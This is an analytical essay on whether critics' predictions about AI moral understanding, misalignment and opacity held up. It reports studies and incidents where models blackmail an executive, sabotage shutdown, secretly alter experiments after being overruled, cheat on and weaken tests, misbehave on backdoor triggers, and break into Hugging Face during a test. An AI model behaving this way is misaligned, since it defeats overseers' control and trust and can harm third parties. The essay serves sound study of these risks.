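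The method also rewards flaws that the judges fail to notice. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct answer.

Written principles replace some of these human judgements. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers using a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrite them. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and these comparisons replaced people's choices about harm in step 1. The procedure depends on the model already understanding words like "harmful" well enough to apply them, which Marcus and Davis thought a network could not learn from data.

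None of these stages gives the finished system a rule it must consult. The computer scientist Cal Newport compares RLHF to the built-in laws of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, and notes that most of Asimov's plots involve odd cases in which the laws produce unsettling behaviour. The comparison makes RLHF seem more binding than it is, because Asimov's robots could not ignore their laws.

Developers can now both train a model not to encourage suicide and run a separate program that checks its replies, so Marcus was wrong that there was no way to build such a check. But in August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That October it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%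 for the previous version. A 9% failure rate is far from the guarantee Marcus wanted, though it comes from deliberately hard cases and is not an estimate for ordinary use.

### Predicting moral judgements

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the first large test, ETHICS, in 2020. It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In the part on justice, for example, a model has to judge whether an excuse for treating someone differently is reasonable. After training on similar examples, the best network averaged 71% on the ordinary questions and 48% on a harder set. The scoring rule often required several related answers to all be right. That network dated from September 2019, about when Marcus said current systems had no way to understand harm. It could classify descriptions of harm to some extent, but not dependably.

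*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a network trained on 1.7 million moral judgements by ordinary people. Human raters agreed with up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, which had no such training. The paper presents this as evidence that scale alone does not give a model human values.

Soon after Delphi went online, visitors found phrases that fooled it. It reportedly approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project. They argued that an average of crowd workers' opinions describes what some people think but cannot settle what is right, and that users may confuse the two when a system answers "it's wrong". This is a fair objection to using Delphi as a moral authority. It is less relevant to whether a network can learn what people value, because the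 goal there is to describe their opinions.

In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of how moral actions were with people's ratings, using 464 short scenarios from earlier psychology studies. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, although nobody had built a moral grammar into it.

A correlation can overstate a model's agreement with people, because it would still be perfect if the model rated every action one point more harshly than they did. Averages also hide disagreement, so a model that gives one typical answer can match the mean of a divided population without representing anyone in it. The raters were mostly Americans, and some of the scenarios may have been in the training data.

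By 2025, researchers had moved from comparing ratings to comparing advice. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a later study by Dillion's group in which people judged models' moral advice as good as a professional ethicist's, or better. The ethicist was the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column for the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to his readers' dilemmas slightly higher than his own. They rated how moral and thoughtful the advice seemed, which depends partly on style. Even so, a program that can write such advice can do more than produce the evasions that Chomsky and colleagues quoted.

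Psychologists sort moral concerns into "foundations" such as care, fairness and loyalty. The same paper describes evidence that researchers can predict which of these a text involves from a simple weighted sum of a model's internal activations, especially in its middle layers. Networks trained on text therefore do form representations of something like justice, although this doesn't establish that the representations control what the models do.

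### Wording, language and culture

A verdict on a dilemma should not depend on whether the question asks about acting or not acting. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested whether it does, using four LLMs and representative samples of Americans. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the researchers switched between the two phrasings, while people's did not. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

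That second result is awkward for both sides. The preference for harm by omission is the first principle of the proposed moral grammar, and the models showed an exaggerated form of it even though they have no innate moral grammar. The researchers compared versions of a model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. They concluded that this training, which was meant to improve the models' conduct, had probably caused both biases in their moral judgement.

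*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of many such tests, finds that LLMs generally avoid harm, favour fairness and reason about consequences, but that their answers do not amount to stable beliefs. Models adapt their moral arguments to the political identity suggested by a prompt, which one researcher called "moral mimicry". Models' scores on a test of principled reasoning designed for people also fall substantially when the language or the prompt changes. According to the review, this suggests that models match the form of principled reasoning without doing it.

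Language matters in other tests too. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) gave three open models moral dilemmas in six languages and asked which kind of ethical reasoning lay behind a person's choice. In one condition, a Llama model scored 57 out of 100 in Spanish but 21 in Arabic. *Tracing Moral Foundations* warns that training mostly on English text can bias a model towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that this bias may persist in models trained on many languages.

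*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) suggests that some of these differences are hard to spot. Whether people advise reporting a crime, for example, may reasonably depend on whether they trust their courts. When the prompts described the institutions explicitly, models' moral answers did not diverge more between languages than usual. When the prompts left the situation ambiguous, the answers diverged more than in control scenarios, and with one exception the divergence was associated with real differences between the language communities' institutions. The models apparently filled in the missing details with assumptions that came with the language, which a user who sees only one language would have no reason to notice.

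These results support the claim that the models are unreliable, but not the critics' claims about what deep learning cannot do. The models' answers correlate too closely with people's for them to have no grasp of moral concepts. Their grasp is not firm, however, because their judgments can change just because a question contains the word "not".

### Knowing what is right and acting on it

All the tests so far measure whether a model can predict what people would judge right. Alignment also requires the model to act on these predictions, even when another goal or reward conflicts with them. A competent fraudster, for example, knows what honest people would condemn and does it anyway. Here, a model "cares" about a value if the value reliably controls its behaviour, whatever the model does or doesn't feel.

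Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into a machine. Davis suggested telling a superintelligent system not to do anything that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. The system could learn their views from their biographies. This proposal is surprising from the future co-author of *Rebooting AI* because it relies on text to supply the values, though only for a machine that already understands what it reads. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. As its title indicates, the reply separates what a system can work out from what it is motivated to do.

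In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that LLMs had changed this debate. He said writers at MIRI had considered it hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use, because the values are too complex to write down. By 2023 anyone could describe a situation to GPT-4 and get a judgement about as sensible as a typical person's. That comes close to having the specification, and Barnett thought people who had expected this step to be hard should become more optimistic. He did not say that GPT-4 would act on these judgements, and he agreed that making an AI care about them was a separate problem.

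Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand human values, and thought the hard part was making it pursue them. Bensinger had made this argument in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett answered that he had never accused them of doubting that an AI would understand human values. He was arguing that people now had a usable way to judge outcomes, before anyone had built a superintelligence, and could use it to train other systems.

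Whether such a judge is good enough depends on how hard another system searches for its mistakes. If the judge badly overrates one plan in a million, someone who checks a thousand random plans will probably find nothing wrong. But a system that searches ten million plans for the highest score has about a 99.995% chance of finding at least one overrated plan, and will choose it if the mistake is large enough. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated a version of this in 2022. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, while the original's score rose at first and then fell.

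Barnett's argument seems right against anyone who held that human values are too complex for a machine to learn from data, including Marcus and Davis, who argued for building them in. It has much less force against people who worried that a machine could learn human values without being motivated to act on them. These are different people with different reasons, so a failed prediction by the first group should not count against the second.

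Marcus's emphasis has shifted towards the second problem. In *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, Marcus (2025) wrote that "alignment without the capacity to follow rules is hopeless", and cited evidence that OpenAI's o3 broke the rules of chess although it could explain them. That December, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said "you can't really align them" because LLMs may do harm even after someone tells them not to. He still blamed a lack of knowledge, in this case a lack of models of the world. The chess example can fit that explanation, since a player who loses track of the pieces will make illegal moves without meaning to. But a machine that breaks a rule it can state is no longer an example of one that lacks the concept.

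### Bad code and general conduct

The most informative experiment on the second half comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a programmer asks for help and receives code with a security hole that nobody mentions. The examples contained no opinions about people or politics, yet the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

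In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the request explained that it was for a computer security class. The model was apparently responding to what the code implied about the character of whoever wrote it. When the researchers included the insecure code only in examples that contained a trigger phrase, the model misbehaved mainly when the phrase appeared, so a test without the phrase would have found almost no misbehavior.

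Other groups found the same effect with different data. Edward Turner and colleagues trained small open models on bad medical advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a model's good behaviour.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to do worse things, such as weakening code meant to detect cheating. They had given the model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real tasks of the kind Anthropic uses. RLHF on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other bad behavior, although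 the model still cheated.

These results are hard to count as a success for the critics, because their theory predicted something else. If networks learned only shallow contingencies, as Marcus said of the Breakout player, then training on insecure code should have affected little besides code. Instead, the models generalised too widely, from one sort of wrongdoing to wrongdoing in general, which they could do only because they had learned what different kinds of wrongdoing have in common. Yudkowsky called the first result possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to then, since it suggested that training had tied different good qualities together. But a small amount of data can also push all of those qualities in the wrong direction at once.

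### A shelved model and a shorter rulebook

By late 2026, developers still could not reliably instil these values through training. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

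OpenAI had years of experience with RLHF and written principles by then, so this is good evidence that the methods do not work reliably. It is not evidence that the model failed to understand honesty, because deceiving someone successfully requires some idea of what they believe. The tests caught the problem before release, but a model that can predict what testers want to see might behave well only during tests. The better it understands people's values, the harder that would be to rule out.

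A month later, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document that sets out how its models should behave. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. The company dropped much of its detailed advice on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

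This is nearly the opposite of what Marcus recommended in 2025, since it relies on a learned understanding of values, while he wanted reliable obedience to rules. The approach requires networks that can represent harm and honesty, and it may still be unsound because narrow training can shift their conduct. A model that has learned the purpose of a rule may handle Asimov's odd cases better, but it can also more easily reason its way to breaking the rule, which is presumably why OpenAI kept the firm boundaries.

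The document also meets part of what Marcus asked for in 2019. Developers now choose a set of values and try to instil them before a model "leaves the factory", rather than relying on whatever the training text contains. However, they do this through further training, not by building in anything innate.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned representations do not "naturally apply" to concepts such as justice (Marcus, 2018) | Limit, "thus far" | Held | The networks of early 2018 showed little sign of such concepts |
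| The same claim, read as a forecast | Limit | Failed | GPT-3.5's moral ratings matched people's closely, and researchers can detect moral categories inside LLMs |
| Current systems "literally have no way" to understand harm (Marcus, 2019) | Limit, "current" | Held in a weaker form | A network of that year could learn to answer many moral questions, but not dependably |
| Nobody can instruct a language model not to be abusive (Marcus, 2021) | Limit | Failed | InstructGPT responded to such instructions within months |
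| Toxicity "is never going to be solved" (Marcus, 2021) | Reliability | Held | Training reduces harmful output, but further training or a determined user can bring it back |
| Such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint" (Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) | Limit | Held in a weaker form | Later models gave advice that people rated as highly as an ethicist's, but wording could still reverse it |
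| They are incapable of moral thinking (Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) | Limit | Untestable as worded | The essay names no performance that would count as moral thinking |
| Children need an innate moral grammar (Mikhail, Dwyer, Hauser) | Limit, about people | Open | Adults can infer such rules from a few examples, but they already have the concepts |
| Machines will need a mandated set of innate values (Marcus, 2019) | Remedy | Held in a weaker form | Developers do have to choose values and instil them, but they do it through training |
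| "You can't really align" LLMs (Marcus, 2025) | Limit | Open | Training improves conduct without making it dependable, and nobody has shown that it never could |

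## Did the critics foresee systems that act against instructions?

A model that does not reliably act on human values might still be fairly safe if it had no aims of its own. Some of the critics expected trained machines to have no such aims, because they would lack much of what evolution built into human minds, including the urge to survive and dominate. Marcus started from a similar premise but expected harm, because he thought a machine without common sense or innate values would make dangerous mistakes and do whatever its users asked.

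### The argument from evolved drives

Two essays from 2019 make the reassuring case: Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* and an article by Zador and LeCun, Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their shared argument runs:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Humans want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did.
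3. Natural selection did not shape AI systems, which have whatever goals people give them.
4. So an AI system, however intelligent, will not seek survival or power unless someone gives it that goal.

Zador and LeCun supported the second step with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight. Zador and LeCun expected AI to bring new weapons, lost jobs and failures in life-critical uses, but they concluded that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command".

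Pinker also called fears about misaligned goals "self-refuting". He said they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He argued that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his own first step, since a machine that understands a request may still have no motive to carry it out.

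### Survival as a means to something else

Most people who worry about AI accept the first two steps. They object to the fourth, because a wish to survive could come from something other than selection or deliberate design. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom later, that protecting itself and gaining resources would help a system achieve almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun in an online debate about the 2019 article, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee.

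Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability q that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch subtracts c points. The robot can expect 1 − q points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch whenever q is greater than c, even though survival is not part of its goal. With q = 0.05 and c = 0.01, disabling the switch raises its expected score from 0.95 to 0.99.

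LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards. A penalty of more than 0.04 points for touching the switch would solve the problem in this example. But the robot could also lock the door or mislead the person, so the designer would need a penalty for each of these, or one general penalty that covers them all. The disagreement is over whether designers can do that.

The calculation also assumes a system that plans ahead to maximise a score, which an LLM may not do. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton limited his version of the claim to sufficiently intelligent agents that can create subgoals.

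Evolved drives might also get into a model through its training text, which evolved creatures wrote. The third step of the argument leaves out this route. The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's view that models may repeat a pattern from science fiction, in which AIs rebel when someone tries to deactivate them. The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* discusses whether selection could shape AI systems too. Zador had suggested elsewhere in 2019 that training a network might do the work of both evolution and learning. If training can supply the knowledge that evolution gave animals, he needs to explain why it could not supply their drives.

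The original conclusion still has defenders, including Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*.

### Tests of resistance and sabotage

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described simulations in which a model managed a fictional company's email. In one, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do this lowered the rates but did not eliminate them. Claude blackmailed him in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 7% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

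Critics of these tests say that the scenarios were artificial. Quanta Magazine describes one in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it an email saying that the company was shutting it down because the company no longer shared that goal. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself elsewhere. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher admitting that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers". The objection is a good one against any estimate of how often models would act this way in an ordinary office. It also applies to Hinton's remark that the chatbots "want to survive like we do", because a model that must pursue a goal at all costs has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't value survival.

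A simpler test supports the same conclusion. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in the models they tested once they stated clearly in the instructions that shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade later reported that some other models still resisted. Much of the resistance seems to have come from trying to finish the task.

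In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models for something other than self-protection. They made each model the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The project aimed to remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent's earlier messages recorded its objections, which the project leader had overruled. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each model.

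| Model | Secretly changed the experiment | Interfered but told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 5 to 8 each |

Altogether, the models interfered without permission in 100 of 240 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such interference and refined them mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test. It acted secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the possibility of a test does not obviously explain its behavior.

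In another scenario, a company founder was hiding from his investors a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 helped him deceive them in one run, but in another it passed the facts to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The models' survival was not at stake in either scenario. When they overrode people, it was apparently because of something like a moral judgement, which neither Pinker nor Marcus had led anyone to expect.

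### The break-in of July 2026

The charge of artificiality is much weaker for an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

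The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, despite recognising in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, adds that some joined to obtain login credentials or shared infrastructure. Omohundro and Bostrom had described much the same behaviour, in which a system seeks resources as a means to an end.

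The agents showed little sign of a survival instinct. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, though some of those that took such risks believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. According to Greenblatt, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A passage quoted in an online discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, records that at least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. So Pinker, Zador and LeCun may have been right that trained machines lack evolved drives, but they were wrong to find this so reassuring, because several hundred agents trying to get a passing score were enough to cause a serious incident.

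Pinker's second argument did worse. He had relied on testing to keep dangerous systems from doing harm, but this incident happened during a test. He had also expected harm to come only from an elementary misunderstanding, but the agents understood that they were exceeding their instructions.

Marcus's emphasis on incompetence partly fits this case, since the attack grew out of a false belief. Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that would have worked, but they did not rely on it because they believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI had never implemented that check. However, the attack also took skill and days of coordination, and no human user had asked for it, so neither incompetence nor misuse describes it well.

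OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact the report. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

Other companies' models have done similar things on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue, so these cases are more ambiguous. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak security, motivated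 reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and does not mention a drive to survive.

### Low risk, but for whose reasons?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It gave four reasons: the models probably could not do much in secret, their known misalignment would do little harm, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of what remained.

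METR responded in October with Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

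METR's judgement that risk was low in mid-2026 is only weak support for Marcus, who has always thought that AI is less capable than its makers claim, because people who fear extinction, such as Yudkowsky, also expect weak systems to be safe. If Marcus's view gave a 95% chance of low risk at that time and Yudkowsky's gave 90%, the judgement would favour Marcus by a factor of only 1.06. It is more awkward for Pinker, Zador and LeCun. They were confident because they thought machines would have no motive to misbehave, and METR did not find the evidence about the models' motives reassuring.

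Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens as capabilities grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from mid-July's models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. If limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection may not last long. Marcus's view depends on the limits being permanent features of deep learning, and several limits that critics attributed to it have already disappeared.

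### How Marcus's view changed

In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said his immediate worry was mediocre AI that was unreliable but widely used, which he considered separate from the question of superintelligence. In 2025 he raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction, though only to a few per cent, and he blamed reckless people more than machines. That year he also began to cite LLMs' failure to follow rules as a reason to pause.

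In *Sam Altman says trust me*, a post of 16 September, Marcus (2026) wrote that he was "not at all sure" that AI would ever attack humans on its own or get very far if it did. He expected bad actors to use it for fraud and attacks on infrastructure. He allowed that misuse could conceivably cause a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, which he put at roughly a tenth as deadly as a nuclear war. The post cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to distrust OpenAI, not as evidence that AI systems act on their own.

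Marcus's tone then became more urgent. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) is an interview from 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump amid concern about AI models "losing control". *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his warning a week later that AI would cost human lives. By 24 October, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), he thought it was "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI had been a net detriment to society. His list of harms included deepfakes, scams, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking, but not agents that disobey their developers. Between 2023 and 2026 he became more worried and more insistent on regulation, but he still expected most of the harm to come from people.

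| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained machines will lack a drive to survive or dominate because they did not evolve (Pinker; Zador and LeCun, 2019) | Limit | Open | Tests have not separated such a drive from task pursuit or imitation, and some agents in July 2026 ended their own runs |
| AI systems "will remain under our command" (Zador and LeCun, 2019) | Limit | Held in a weaker form | No takeover has occurred, but hundreds of agents knowingly exceeded their instructions for days |
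| Fears about misaligned goals are "self-refuting" (Pinker, 2019) | Limit | Failed | Agents that understood their instructions broke them during a test |
| Self-protection and resource-seeking can arise as means to other goals (Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom) | Limit, denied | Held | Agents sought credentials to pass a test, and o3 resisted shutdown while finishing its work |
| Mediocre AI and misuse can do serious harm without superintelligence (Marcus, 2023) | Reliability | Held | Scams, deepfakes and hacking did not require it, though the July break-in was neither simple error nor misuse |
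| AI may never attack humans on its own, or get far if it does (Marcus, 2026) | Limit, hedged | Open | Agents attacked a company's computers unprompted, but METR judged the risk of catastrophe from mid-2026 models to be low |

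## Are trained networks as opaque as predicted?

If supervisors could read a model's aims from its internals, they would not have to infer them from its behaviour in tests, which the model may recognise as tests. Marcus's 2018 appraisal gave little hope of this. Its fifth heading was "Deep learning thus far is not sufficiently transparent". Marcus wrote that a network's parameters have no readable labels and that most observers would consider networks as a whole "something of a black box". He thought this opacity could be a liability in medical diagnosis or financial trading, where people may want to know how a system reached a decision. He also thought it could make any larger system that contained a network much harder to debug.

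The critics mostly imply the companion claim, that people can inspect and debug systems built from symbols. Marcus came closest to stating it when he cited an observation by Google's Peter Norvig that machine learning as yet lacked the "transparency and debuggability of classical programming". But classical programming means ordinary software, and a very large system of logical rules might not be as easy to inspect.

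### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to inspect a network, recording what makes each neuron active, often fails because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, using these activations:

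- rabbits: (1, 0)
- bridges: (−0.5, 0.87)
- debts: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron has the same value for bridges and debts, so you can't tell them apart from that neuron alone. The two neurons together distinguish all three concepts. But the scheme only works if few concepts occur at once, because when all three do, their pairs add up to (0, 0), the same values the neurons have when no concept is present.

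A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations, without labelling any of them. It approximates each list of activations, h, as a weighted sum Σ aᵢdᵢ, where each dᵢ is a direction called a feature and each weight aᵢ is zero or positive. One version of the training minimises

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × (number of features with aᵢ above zero).

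The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many features. In the example, (−0.5, 0.87) could mean one unit of bridges, or two units of bridges plus one each of rabbits and debts. The second term favours one unit of bridges because it uses fewer features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. So Marcus's complaint about missing labels is no longer entirely true.

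A list of active features doesn't show how the concepts fit together. If features for "user", "tester" and "deceive" are active, a supervisor can't tell from the list alone who is deceiving whom. The tensor products that McCoy and colleagues found in LLMs do capture how concepts fit together.

### How a model plans a rhyme

A circuit is a set of features that affect one another on the way from input to output. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, introduced a method for finding circuits, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku:

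1. Train a more readable replacement for the model's neurons. This one had 30 million features.
2. Run a single prompt through the replacement. Add back whatever it gets wrong as unexplained "error", and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. Discard the weak links, then group and label the features that remain.
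4. Suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model, and see whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step is an intervention, which is necessary because the diagram describes the replacement, and the original model might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

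In the best-known example from "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. A model that writes one word at a time might instead be expected to look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated the features for the two candidate words. The "rabbit" features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like", which set up the comparison.

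To test this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the likely last word only when they did it at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem about the moon, the injection changed the whole line and not just the last word. Claude originally ended the line with "the peaceful night", but after the injection it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

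This is good evidence that Claude planned the rhymes in these poems. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether their tool had missed the planning or Claude had improvised. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

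Interventions can also be artificial. In an experiment on opposites, the researchers had to set the replacement features to six times their normal strength to make Claude give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym. One crucial link in that circuit ran through the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. An auditor can therefore use a circuit to show that a mechanism exists, but can't use a harmless-looking diagram to rule out harmful mechanisms elsewhere.

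### Features against simple probes

A tougher test is whether features help with a practical task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests, including those with "jailbreaks", text meant to get a model to drop its safeguards. They compared features with a linear probe, which requires no theory of how the network works. The probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, w · h + b, with weights fitted to labelled examples.

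The team expected features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns. They tested this on 3,850 examples, including new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous prompt. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

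The probe scored 0.999. Detectors that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seems to have discarded useful information, because a probe that used its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one that used the original activations.

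The comparison was slightly unfair to features, because inspecting them had revealed a flaw in the data that the team fixed before training the probe. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Without the fix, the probe might have learned the same shortcut. The team still concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to be a game-changer and made basic research on them a lower priority.

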